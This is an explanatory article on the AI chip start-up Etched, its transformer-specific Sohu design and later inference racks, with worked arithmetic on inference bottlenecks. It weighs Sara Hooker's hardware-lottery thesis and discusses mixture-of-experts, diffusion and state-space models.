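# Etched, the transformer and the debate over hardware lock-in

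## Etched's chips from 2022 to 2026

Etched, a company in San Jose, California, designs chips for running AI models. Gavin Uberti, Robert Wachen and Chris Zhu founded it in 2022 after dropping out of Harvard. In June 2024 they announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and most other well-known AI systems. They expected transformers to stay dominant, partly because existing hardware and software already favoured them. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had described the same mechanism in 2020 as a danger to research. She called it the hardware lottery, in which an idea can win because it suits the available machines, not because it is better. It is an open question whether chips such as Sohu could lock the field into one design, especially as Etched says the racks it began shipping in July 2026 also run models that are not transformers.

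### Transformers and the chips that run them

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer passes the tokens through a stack of attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which multiplies large grids of numbers. Many of those numbers are the model's weights, the values it learned in training. Reiner Pope, who heads the rival chip company MatX, explains in *Chip design from the bottom up* (2026) that a matrix multiplication repeats one small step, which is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. An AI chip therefore needs many multiply-add circuits and has to keep them in use.

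Inference, which means running a trained model rather than training it, has two phases, and the chip is harder to keep busy in the second. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, so it can use each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Because each token depends on the one before, the chip has to fetch all the weights again for every new token. It also has to fetch the KV cache, the stored attention data for all earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. According to *How to Win the Largest Market in AI* (Raghuram and Wang, 2026), written for the venture firm a16z, an investor in Etched, a chip in decode performs only a couple of simple operations on each byte it reads.

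The number of operations a workload performs per byte of data it moves from memory determines whether computing or memory is the bottleneck. Every chip has a balance point, its arithmetic speed divided by its memory speed. If a workload falls below that point, the multiply-add circuits sit idle while data arrives. Operators raise the ratio by batching, which means serving many users together so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. Raghuram and Wang note that batching makes each user wait longer. Batching also doesn't raise the ratio for the KV cache, because every conversation has its own.

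A GPU, such as those Nvidia sells, performs many calculations in parallel and can run almost any program. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is designed for one kind of task, which saves the transistors and power that a general processor uses to interpret and schedule arbitrary instructions. Google's TPU is an ASIC for neural networks in general, while Etched wanted to build one for a single architecture, the transformer.

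### The Sohu announcement

Uberti traces the idea to a job writing assembly code for cheap Arm processors. In the Masters of Scale podcast interview *Etched is ready to disrupt the AI chip market*, he recalled that only a tiny part of each chip did the arithmetic. Most of a programmer's effort went into getting data to the right place at the right time.

In June 2024 Etched set out its plan in a post titled *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*. Because the company had built the transformer architecture into Sohu's circuits, the chip could not run the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements, the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2, older image generators such as Stable Diffusion 2, or convolutional and recurrent networks in general. It would not train models either. Etched wrote that "our chips will be useless" if a new architecture displaced transformers, and Uberti told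 SiliconANGLE (2024) that the company would not survive if transformers went away.

Etched's commercial reasoning was that a custom chip project costs $50 million to $100 million, so a company that spends $10 billion on inference for one model would recover that cost by saving 1%.

Etched claimed that, in return for the lost flexibility, a server with eight Sohu chips would produce more than 500,000 tokens per second running Llama 3 70B, Meta's openly available model with 70 billion weights, and would replace 160 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. It also claimed that Sohu would use over 90% of its arithmetic capacity, compared with about 30% for a GPU. These figures were projections, as Etched did not receive its first chips until 2026.

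The figure of 500,000 tokens per second has to include prompt tokens. Etched specified prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. Each token takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 140 billion. At 500,000 tokens per second, the server would need 70,000 trillion operations per second, or 8,750 trillion for each of its eight chips. If the figure covered only output, the server would also have to process 16 prompt tokens for every output token, and each chip would need about 149,000 trillion operations per second. An H100 peaks at roughly 2,000 trillion in the same eight-bit format. On the plausible reading, about 29,000 of the 500,000 tokens per second would be output and the rest would be prompt tokens.

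Uberti told Masters of Scale that eight H100s reach around 30,000 tokens per second on the same test, which makes the claimed advantage about 16-fold (the announcement's figure of 160 GPUs implies 20-fold). Higher utilization would account for roughly a factor of three. The remaining factor of five would have to come from fitting more arithmetic circuits onto each chip, and Etched offered a calculation to show that there was room for them.

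### Counting transistors

The calculation starts from the H100's 528 tensor cores, the parts of the GPU that multiply matrices. Each contains 4 × 8 × 16 = 512 multiply-add circuits, which gives 270,336 on the chip. At two operations per circuit per clock cycle and a clock of 1.83 gigahertz, this count matches the H100's official speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Etched estimated that each circuit takes 10,000 transistors, so the circuits that multiply matrices use 2.7 billion, only about 3.3% of the H100's 80 billion. Etched attributed the vast majority of a GPU's area to programmability.

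The 3.3% is a sound count, but the other 96.7% is not all for programmability. A transformer chip needs registers and on-chip memory to hold numbers near the circuits that use them, controllers for the main memory, and links to other chips, since a model such as Llama 3 70B runs across several. It also needs units for the steps of attention that are not matrix multiplication. *Breaking down Etched's Sohu*, in the newsletter wafer, cites a measurement by Lin and colleagues showing that the units for such steps on one of Amazon's AI chips run about 40 times slower than its matrix units. A chip that specializes in attention may well need more non-matrix circuitry than a general one has. Etched published no breakdown of what it could remove, and Uberti's remark about moving data suggests that much of the remainder is necessary.

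Still, by Etched's figure for transistors per circuit, a fivefold increase in multiply-add circuits would take only about 13 billion transistors. Transistor count was probably never what limited the number of circuits. Supplying that many circuits with data and power is harder, and Etched discussed the data problem in the same post.

### Does inference need more arithmetic?

An obvious objection to Sohu was that memory bandwidth limits inference, so extra computing capacity would go unused. Etched replied that this was no longer true for models such as Llama 3. In its example, a server combines both phases of inference in one batch, with 2,048 prompt tokens from a new conversation and one output token from each of 127 conversations already under way. At 140 billion operations per token, the batch's 2,175 tokens require about 304 trillion operations.

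This has to be compared with the amount of data the chip must read. The weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each. Etched calculated a KV cache of 72 GB by multiplying 127 conversations by 64 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, 2,175 tokens, 2 (one key and one value) and 2 bytes per number. But Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which makes the cache about 90 GB. Etched may have used the model's number of attention heads, which is 64, by mistake.

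The correction barely matters to Etched's argument. Leaving out the prompt matters a great deal:

| | Prompt and output tokens together | Output tokens alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the batch | 2,175 | 127 |
| Operations | 304 trillion | 17.8 trillion |
| Weights and cache read | 230 GB | 230 GB |
| Operations per byte | about 1,300 | about 77 |

Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, performs 989 trillion operations per second and reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so arithmetic and memory reads take equal time at about 206 operations per byte. The mixed batch requires far more operations per byte than that. An H200 would need more than six times its arithmetic speed before memory became the limit on this batch, and Etched saw an opportunity there. Memory is already the limit for the batch of output tokens, which requires far fewer operations per byte. At full speed,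 an H200 would finish the arithmetic in 18 milliseconds but spend 48 reading memory, so additional multiply-add circuits would not make it faster.

Larger batches would not help much either. Each additional conversation adds 140 billion operations but also 0.7 GB of cache, so the ratio of operations to bytes for output alone cannot rise above about 196, however many users share the weights. That is still below the H200's balance point, and longer conversations lower the limit.

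The case for Sohu therefore depended on the ratio of prompt tokens to output tokens. An H200 reaches its balance point with fewer than two prompt tokens per output token. A chip with five times the arithmetic speed and the same memory speed would need about twelve, if the cache stays the same size. Etched's benchmark used sixteen. The company defended that choice by pointing out that most AI products have much longer prompts than answers, and that even a new conversation with Anthropic's Claude began with over 1,000 tokens of standing instructions. This was reasonable in mid-2024, but it applies less well to coding agents and long-context reasoning, the workloads that Raghuram and Wang singled out two years later. Users of these cannot easily accept the delays that large batches cause.

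### What Etched shipped

For two years after the announcement, Etched published little. In December 2025 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $5 billion. *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investment firm Stripes led the round. Early in 2026 the first chips came back from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and worked without a redesign. On 30 June the company presented its product in *Frontier Inference Clusters* (Etched, 2026). It sells complete racks, with chips, cooling, power supply and networking of its own design. It also announced customer contracts worth over $1 billion.

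Etched named two technologies behind the racks, and each addresses a weakness in the argument for Sohu. The first is low voltage inference, which reduces power use. Etched had blamed programmability for the GPU's limited arithmetic capacity in 2024, but in 2026 it blamed heat, saying that as an AI chip uses more of its arithmetic circuits, it draws more power and slows its clock to avoid overheating, often sustaining less than half its rated speed. Etched runs its multiply-add circuits at under half the usual voltage. In *Etched*, written for the investor Kleiner Perkins, Hamid (2026) explains that a circuit's switching power scales roughly with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that power to about a quarter.

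Pope explains in general terms that the faster a chip's clock, the higher the voltage its signals need to settle in time. A low-voltage chip must therefore run more slowly, or its designers must shorten the paths that signals travel. Etched can compensate by placing more circuits on the chip, and it claims several times the arithmetic density of other AI chips. It also claims to sustain over 80% of peak speed on very large mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward blocks. This design would benefit any model that consists mainly of matrix multiplication, not only transformers, so an advantage based on low voltage gives Etched less reason to exclude other architectures than one based on removing programmability.

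The second technology, cluster scale memory, is for decode, the phase in which Sohu's extra arithmetic would have helped least. AI chips usually combine a small amount of fast memory on the chip (SRAM) with larger, slower stacks beside it (HBM). Some of Etched's competitors rely on SRAM alone, which gives quick answers but holds little data. Etched uses both and links the chips in a rack (32 in the first generation) through its own connection, so each chip can read the others' memory with little delay.

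The first rack went to Jane Street, a trading firm, in July 2026. Etched announced $300 million in funding at a valuation of $10.3 billion on 23 July in *Accelerating Inference* (2026), and another $700 million at $21 billion on 18 August in *From Zero to One* (2026). Jane Street led the August round and said it was "pleased with the early results" of its tests. TNW's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street* points out that the firm was not a disinterested customer, since it had already invested in Etched before it took delivery.

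### From transformers to inference in general

In its press release for the June launch, Etched (2026) listed Mamba among the models running on its systems, alongside DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a fixed-size summary of past text instead of a growing KV cache. Etched had named this class of model as a threat to its chips in 2024. In the August release, Etched (2026) wrote that its clusters were already running "non-transformer designs".

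Etched has not publicly explained the change. In its June release, the company described its founding belief as a need for faster, cheaper and more abundant inference, without mentioning transformers. Hamid, an investor, comes closest to giving a reason. He recalls that the founders began with a bet on transformers, and that "as the market evolved, that thesis expanded to inference more broadly", but he does not say what in the market prompted this. Raghuram and Wang, writing for another investor, state that "despite the origin story" the product is "not a transformer-only machine". Radical Ventures, a third investor, still calls the architecture "transformer-native" in *Etched*. Both descriptions can be true if Etched designed the chip around transformers and left it flexible enough for other models, but the company has published too little about the circuits to show whether it did.

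It is also unclear whether the 2026 chip is a descendant of Sohu. Etched does not use the name in its 2026 announcements, but reporters continued to use it. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) described Sohu as a chip designed to run transformers at maximum efficiency, and Forkast applied the name to a product that, according to Wachen, can run Mamba. The manufacturing process suggests that the chips are related, since Etched announced Sohu for TSMC's four-nanometre generation and the new chip uses N4P, which belongs to that generation. Etched presents the new chip as its first, so no earlier one seems to have reached production. Either Sohu became the 2026 chip and can run more kinds of model than Etched had announced, or Etched abandoned it before manufacture. If Sohu became the 2026 chip, then either the warning that a new architecture would make the chips useless was too strong, or the design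 changed after June 2024.

Independent measurements would help, especially a comparison of Mamba's speed on Etched's racks and on GPUs, because a chip can run a model poorly. eWEEK's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) reported on 1 July that the company had released no third-party benchmark results. Etched had promised to share more about performance over the summer, but its August announcements contained no speed figures. *Partnering with Etched*, by the investor Sequoia Capital, says the system excels on everything from large mixture-of-experts models to Mamba, but it also gives no numbers.

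## The hardware lottery and the case for transformer dominance

In its 2024 announcement of Sohu, Etched wrote, "We believe in the hardware lottery." The term comes from *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay Hooker wrote as a researcher at Google. She defined a hardware lottery as a case in which an idea succeeds because it fits the machines and programming tools that researchers already have, rather than because it is "superior to alternative research directions". An idea that suits the available hardware but would have won on any other hardware too does not meet this definition.

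Software matters too. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, and the field's two favourite languages, LISP and Prolog, were good at expressing such rules. Researchers who wanted to build neural networks mostly had to use low-level languages such as C++. Hooker doubts that anyone can separate the popularity of symbolic AI from the tools that made it convenient.

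A hardware lottery can favor an idea before anyone has adopted it, whereas a network effect makes a product more useful to each user as more people adopt it. Chipmakers built GPUs for video games, and the chips turned out to suit neural networks, which few people were using at the time. Network effects can then widen the favored idea's lead. The economist Paul David described this kind of history in 1985, using the QWERTY keyboard as his example.

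The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" resembles the hardware lottery, but it holds that the winning method deserves to win because it can use more computation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) quotes his 2019 conclusion that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Hooker argues that the machines on sale partly decide which methods can use more computation. A method that scales well on GPUs might scale badly on other hardware, so a run of winners that all scaled well on GPUs fits both accounts.

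### Evidence from neural networks

Hooker's main example is deep learning, which waited about three decades for suitable machines. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, in 1963 and reinvented it twice by 1988. By 1989 they were using it to train convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same small set of weights. But the CPUs of the time passed all their data through a single channel to memory, which made them poor at matrix multiplication. Several groups built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most were better suited to logic programming, and they sold too few to fund better ones. Researchers began to train networks on GPUs only in the 2000s.

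One comparison gives a sense of the difference. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, by Hooker's account, another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The idea was much the same on both machines, so the gap says something about hardware and little about merit. (It also suggests that a rich enough company could make the idea work on the wrong hardware.)

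Deep learning fits both halves of the definition fairly well, because it lost at first and won later. Hardware had changed by then, but much larger labelled datasets had also arrived in the same years. Hooker allows for this, holding that a breakthrough needs several conditions at once and fails if any one of them is missing.

Saphra and colleagues describe a similar history in machine translation. Researchers put a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, but the idea attracted little interest until 2014. As GPUs grew more powerful, research on fully neural translation expanded rapidly. Neural systems swept the field's annual competitions within two years, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016.

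Hooker's evidence about newer chips is thinner. It concerns capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects and the relationships between parts and wholes better than convolutional networks do. Paul Barham and Michael Isard described in 2019 how hard capsule networks were to train on specialized hardware. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which favour large matrix multiplications. This shows that an unusual idea is at a disadvantage on such chips, but not that capsule networks would have won without that disadvantage, and Hooker does not claim that they would.

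### Measuring the cost of unusual tools

Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, tried to measure that penalty in *The Grand Illusion* (2023). To avoid favouring popular models, they tested individual functions instead of whole programs, using three machine-learning libraries, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. From each library they took the 20 most used functions and five random ones from each tenth of the usage ranking, with a few exclusions. They ran the library's own tests for those functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and on one of Google's TPUs.

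| | PyTorch | TensorFlow | JAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions sampled | 63 | 65 | 63 |
| Failed partly or completely on the GPU | 8% | 22% | 2% |
| Failed partly or completely on the TPU | 44% | 29% | 3% |
| Slower on the TPU, among those timed on both | 100% | 96% | 8% |

Of the 43 PyTorch functions that the team could time on both chips, 35 were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function slowed from 0.16 milliseconds to 948 milliseconds. Even among PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46% failed at least partly on the TPU.

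PyTorch and JAX ran on the same TPU, so the chip alone cannot explain PyTorch's failures. JAX's developers built it around the compiler that TPUs use, while PyTorch added support for that compiler later, through a separate library. Across the three libraries, the most common reason for failure was that nobody had written the operation for that chip. Much of the barrier is therefore missing software, which a determined company can write.

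The slowdowns would probably be smaller in practice. The tests were tiny, so fixed overheads such as moving data to the chip take up a larger share of the time than they would in a training run lasting weeks, a difference Mince and colleagues acknowledge. They used software versions from 2022 and 2023. They also measured the slowdown from moving code between chips, which is related to but not the same as the slowdown from training an unusual architecture.

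### The missing counterfactual

Showing that an idea won the hardware lottery would require knowing how its rivals would have performed on different hardware, and Hooker concedes that it is "hard to model the counterfactual". Deep learning was eventually tested on suitable hardware when GPUs arrived, but any rival to the transformer that still lacks such hardware has not been. The transformer's good fit with GPUs therefore does not show whether a better architecture lost because it lacked a suitable chip or whether there was no better architecture.

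The definition also depends on what "superior" means. If it includes cost, then an idea that runs cheaply on the machines people own is better in that respect, and the second half of the definition, that the idea did not win by being superior, would almost never hold. The thesis works only if each idea is judged on hardware that suits it, but hardly anyone will pay for such hardware until the idea has succeeded.

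Architectures sometimes fit the available hardware by design rather than luck. The transformer's inventors chose a design that handles all the tokens of a training text in parallel, partly because GPUs are efficient at parallel work. Saphra and colleagues accept that deep learning won the hardware lottery because of GPUs, but they point out that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so creating a market for them.

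In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026), an independent researcher, applies Hooker's thesis to the transformer and calls it the "path of least resistance". He argues that the brain uses different structures for different tasks and that AI should do the same, though he grants that the hardware lottery does not prove the alternatives superior. A good fit with GPUs cannot by itself explain what happened with images, where GPUs first made convolutional networks successful, but those networks then lost ground to transformers on the same kind of chip. Seol may be right that large quantities of training data made up for the transformer's less suitable design.

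### Etched's case for the transformer

Etched based its business on the same mechanism. The company predicted that transformers would "dominate every major AI compute market before alternatives are ready". Its first reason was scale. It calculated that Meta had used 50,000 times as much computation on its 400-billion-weight Llama model as OpenAI had used on GPT-2 five years earlier, and wrote that scale was the only trick that had kept working for decades. If so, AI companies will mostly spend their money on larger versions of what they already have.

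In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger models are always better. She answered in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that they often aren't. Her examples include Llama-3 8B, which outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many weights. She credits techniques that add little training computation, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, highlights her point that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss (its error in predicting text), not its performance on particular tasks.

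Because these comparisons set newer small models against older large ones, they are good evidence that methods improved but weaker evidence that size has stopped helping. Training a small model on a lot of text can also take as much computation as training a large one on less. Hooker made a narrower claim more recently in a conference talk, *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (Hooker, 2026). She accepted that frontier models remain large but predicted that labs would not increase the size of their pre-trained models another fourfold under the current architecture, which she considers saturated. She added that a new architecture could change that. Like Etched, she has a financial stake in the answer. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, describes her company, Adaption Labs, as a bet on smaller models.

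Even if scale drives capability, labs might not keep scaling transformers. Sutton's lesson favours any method that makes good use of computation, and another architecture might use it better.

Etched argued that model architectures had converged, describing GPT-2, from 2019, and Llama 3, from 2024, as nearly identical except in scale. Even if that is right, five years is a short record on which to base a chip design. Hooker estimates that a chip takes two to three years to develop and, citing Google's Jeff Dean, says that its intended use must last more than three years for the hardware to pay for itself. A designer therefore has to look at least five years ahead, which is as long as the whole period Etched cited.

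Etched's post also contains a counterexample to the idea that good hardware and software support keeps an architecture dominant. Etched wrote that when it started in 2022, image and video generators were U-Nets (a convolutional design) and self-driving cars relied on convolutional networks, but that by 2024 the top models in every domain were transformers. Transformers replaced the older designs even though those designs ran well on GPUs and had mature software.

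Etched next argued that a 1% saving on $10 billion of inference would pay for a custom chip. Hooker gives a similar price for a chip, $30 million to $80 million, but uses it to explain why hardware designers avoid unproven ideas. Etched's calculation leaves out the risk. If the chip costs $100 million and saves 1%, the buyer breaks even only if it stays useful for all $10 billion of work. A 10% saving would be worth $1 billion, so the project would be worth trying if its chance of success were better than one in ten.

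The bigger weakness is that this reasoning supports custom chips in general, including TPUs, which run many kinds of network and could also deliver a 1% saving. Etched also compared its position with that of the Bitcoin-mining chips that displaced GPUs around 2014. But the Bitcoin protocol fixes the calculation that miners perform, while AI developers are free to change the architecture of their next models.

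Uberti also expected the cost of training to discourage a move away from the transformer. He told Masters of Scale that people can afford to try new things when a model costs $100,000, but that doing so is much harder at $100 million or $1 billion. The host, an investor in Etched, added that the interview took place before the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that cheaper training was possible.

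Labs can test a new architecture by training small versions and using scaling laws to predict how a full-size one would perform. Etched cited OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's performance this way. Its objection was more about priorities than cost. It argued that labs would do better to spend their time building features on top of transformers than repeating such tests for a new architecture.

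Amazon has since found a cheaper way to switch to a different architecture. *Can we change an AI model's architecture without retraining it from scratch?* (Zancato, 2026) describes Priming, a method that reuses the weights of a trained transformer to build a model with a more efficient architecture. Priming costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so under $1 million for a $100 million model, and the new model can have up to twice the throughput. The method still needs a trained transformer to start from, so it makes abandoning the transformer much cheaper for inference, which is Etched's market, but not for the original training run.

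Labs are also still funding research on architectures. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that brought him and some of his colleagues back from his start-up. The hire suggests that OpenAI is still looking for a successor to the transformer, though it does not prove that one exists.

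### Uberti's comparison with x86

The last part of Etched's case was that software and chips built for transformers would extend the transformer's lead. Uberti compared this to x86, the instruction set of most Intel processors. An instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out, and a program compiled for one set does not run directly on another. There used to be many instruction sets. Once x86 had become popular enough, Uberti said, developers wrote software for it, which attracted more users and in turn more software. He thought the same would happen with transformers. Someone who builds a new transformer can use existing software and hardware, while someone who builds another kind of model has to write their own software and use chips that don't suit the model. Transformers therefore give better research results, which attract more investment and lead to still better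 results.

There is decent evidence for this cycle. Mince and colleagues recorded the kind of failures one would expect away from the well-supported path. Etched listed popular inference libraries that have special code for transformers, and pointed out that Nvidia's newer chips have special support for transformers too. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) is a more surprising example. Extropic makes chips that compute with random fluctuations, and it expects them eventually to lead to entirely new kinds of model. But in September 2026 it presented transformer-like models adapted to its Z1 chip, because so much of the world's AI hardware is used to run transformers.

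The comparison with x86 is weaker when it comes to how hard it is to switch. Anyone who wanted to replace x86 had to persuade thousands of software companies to rebuild their programs. Most applications of a language model only send it text and get text back, so the developer can change the model's layers without users having to do anything. The work falls on a few labs and the people who maintain inference software. x86 also took over only PCs and servers, while phones and many cheaper devices went to Arm processors.

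### Where Hooker and Etched part

Hooker and Etched agree that hardware helps determine which ideas win and that specialized chips strengthen the effect. But when Etched explained the hardware lottery, it said only that the winning models are the ones that run fastest and cheapest on hardware. It left out Hooker's clause that the winning idea does not win because it is superior to the alternatives. The omission hardly matters to a chip company, since its chips sell equally well whether the transformer won on merit or by luck. Hooker's argument depends on the clause, though, because research has lost nothing if the best idea won anyway.

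Hooker did not oppose specialized chips as such. She called matrix multiplication a safe target for them, and wrote that betting heavily on specialized hardware makes sense if future breakthroughs depend on giving deep neural networks ever more data and computation. She doubted that they do, partly because the human brain runs on about as much power as an electric shaver. She proposed making it cheaper to try new combinations of hardware, software and algorithm, for instance through reconfigurable chips, more portable programming languages and sustained public funding.

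Sohu depended on more than Hooker's condition. If large neural networks without attention layers replaced transformers, they would still count as deep neural networks on her terms, but Sohu would have nothing to run. The racks Etched began shipping in 2026, which it says can also run other models, are closer to the bet she thought could be reasonable.

Etched wrote in 2024 that chips like Sohu would mark "the point of no return", because a rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu. Etched claimed a 16- to 20-fold advantage for Sohu, so an architecture five times as efficient as the transformer on the same GPU would still lose. Etched presented this as a lasting competitive advantage, but it is also nearly the outcome Hooker warned about. Etched promised to build a chip for any rival architecture that met that condition. By Hooker's estimate, this would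 take two to three years, and Etched itself took about four years from its founding to its first delivery.

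## Mixture-of-experts, state-space and diffusion models

Etched's prediction was about transformers, a term that covers more in late 2026 than it did in June 2024. Mixture-of-experts models keep attention and change the feed-forward layers. Diffusion is a way of generating output that works with transformers and other networks. State-space models replace attention, so they are the most direct test of the prediction, although most large models with state-space layers also keep some attention.

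### Mixture-of-experts

In a dense transformer such as Llama 3, every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits its feed-forward layers into many blocks, called experts, and adds a small network called a router. The router scores the experts for each token, and the layer sends the token through the few with the highest scores and sums their outputs, weighted by score. The Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* points out that the router chooses experts separately for each token at each layer, so the same word can take different paths in different contexts.

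Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Kimi (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion weights, and its router picks 16 of 896 experts. Kimi's model card lists 104 billion active weights, the ones used for any one token. K3 therefore has 40 times as many weights as Llama 3 70B but does only about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token. The chips still have to store all 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 TB at four bits each.

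Routing also makes batching less effective. Each K3 expert receives, on average, one token in 56, and the chip can reuse that expert's weights only for those tokens. Etched's 2024 calculation used a batch of 2,175 prompt and output tokens, so the chip used each Llama weight 2,175 times per read. With K3, the same batch would use each expert weight about 39 times. At two bytes per weight, that is 39 operations per byte, far below the threshold of 206 at which arithmetic becomes the limit on an H200. Four-bit weights raise the ratio to about 155, but the H200 does eight-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so the threshold rises to about 412. Etched's argument that inference needs more arithmetic held for the dense model in its benchmark, but a model like K3 would need a batch roughly three to five times larger for it to hold.

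Operators can assemble such batches by spreading one model over many chips, and Kimi recommends at least 64 for K3. The links between chips must then carry each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and back. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model with 1.6 trillion weights and 49 billion active, calculates how fast those links must be. An expert of inner width *d* multiplies a token, which is a list of *h* numbers, by three matrices of *h* × *d* weights, and this takes 6*hd* operations. Sending the token at one byte per number and returning the result at two takes 3*h* bytes. That makes 2*d* operations per byte, or 6,144 for this model.

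At that ratio, an H100 running at its eight-bit peak would need about 325 GB per second of link bandwidth to keep computing while data travels. A chip with five times the arithmetic speed would need five times the bandwidth. DeepSeek's engineers see little benefit in links faster than the ratio requires. They also ask chipmakers to leave enough power for arithmetic, memory and links to run at full load together. This is close to the heat problem that Etched says its low-voltage circuits address.

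Etched did not mention MoE in its June 2024 post, but it wrote that Sohu "supports all of today's models" from Google, Meta, OpenAI and others, and Google had by then described Gemini 1.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. Analytics India Magazine's *The World's First Transformer Supercomputer Etched into Silicon* had already reported a more specific claim, that Sohu would have 144 GB of memory per chip, handle MoE models and scale to 100 trillion weights. Eight such chips would hold 1,152 GB, enough for DeepSeek-V4's weights at about four bits each (800 GB) but not for K3's. At four bits each, 100 trillion weights would need about 350 chips. Sohu could probably have run MoE models, since an expert does the same matrix multiplications as an ordinary feed-forward layer. But the only speed Etched published was for a dense model, which is the easier case for a chip with a lot of arithmetic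 capacity.

MoE has since become the usual design for very large models. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 in the same main line of development, in which a router picks a few of many small experts for each token. The survey also notes that MoE does not depend on attention. Jamba, for example, combines experts with both attention and Mamba layers.

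### Diffusion

To train a diffusion model for images, researchers add noise to pictures and teach a network to remove it. To generate an image, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of passes through the network at tens to hundreds per image. The method does not require a particular kind of network.

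Stable Diffusion 2, which Sohu could not run, used a mainly convolutional U-Net with some attention layers. In 2023 researchers replaced the U-Net with a transformer that treats patches of a compressed image as tokens, and Stable Diffusion 3 did the same in 2024. Etched said that Sohu would run Stable Diffusion 3, but did not explain which processor would run the small convolutional network that the model still uses to turn the finished result into pixels. Image generators that do not use diffusion have also moved to transformers. Tselepi and colleagues describe a rival line that produces images as sequences of tokens.

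Image diffusion models do a lot of arithmetic for each weight the chip reads from memory. Stable Diffusion 3 divides a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches and processes them all in every pass, so the chip uses each weight 4,096 times per read. In this respect, image diffusion resembles prefill, the phase for which Sohu was best suited.

Diffusion language models apply some of the same approach to text. A typical one starts with a row of blanks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and repeats. LLaDA, which researchers at Renmin University and Ant Group published in 2025, does this with a transformer of 8 billion weights. Its attention layers relate each token to both earlier and later ones, as those of Stable Diffusion 3 do, so this alone should not have prevented LLaDA from running on Sohu.

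If such a model fills in 32 tokens over eight passes, it reads its weights eight times, while an ordinary model would read them 32 times. But every pass processes all 32 tokens, so each finished token takes eight times as much arithmetic. For a single user, whose wait depends on memory speed, the text could arrive up to four times sooner. On a server that already has enough users to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, the same text could cost up to eight times as much to generate. Diffusion becomes more favorable as a chip's arithmetic capacity grows relative to its memory speed, so it suits Sohu's design better than ordinary decoding did.

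The start-up Inception reported in 2025 that its Mercury coding model generated more than 1,000 tokens per second on an H100, and Google showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, the same year. Diffusion is still less common for text than left-to-right generation, which DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and the other large open models discussed below use.

### State-space models

A state-space model (SSM) reads text one token at a time and updates a summary of fixed size, called the state. In simplified form:

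*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ*x*ₜ  and  *y*ₜ = *c*ₜ*h*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the current input, *h*ₜ the state and *y*ₜ the output. The factor *a*ₜ sets how much of the old state is kept, *b*ₜ sets how the new input is added to it, and *c*ₜ sets how the output is computed from the state. Earlier SSMs used the same three factors for every token. Mamba computes them from each token, so it can keep a name in the state and let a filler word fade.

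A transformer's KV cache, by contrast, grows with every token. In Llama 3 70B, it takes up about 0.33 MB per token across all 80 layers at two bytes per number, or 43 GB for 131,072 tokens. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives roughly 320 GB for a model of this size at one million tokens, which is about the same per token.

If a designer replaced Llama's attention layers with Mamba-2 layers of the usual proportions, each layer's state would hold 128 numbers for each of 16,384 channels. The full state would take up 0.34 GB however long the text, as much as Llama's cache for 1,024 tokens. Beyond that length the SSM needs less memory than the cache, and at 131,072 tokens it needs 1/128 as much. Like a KV cache, the state belongs to one conversation, so batching does not reduce the work of reading it.

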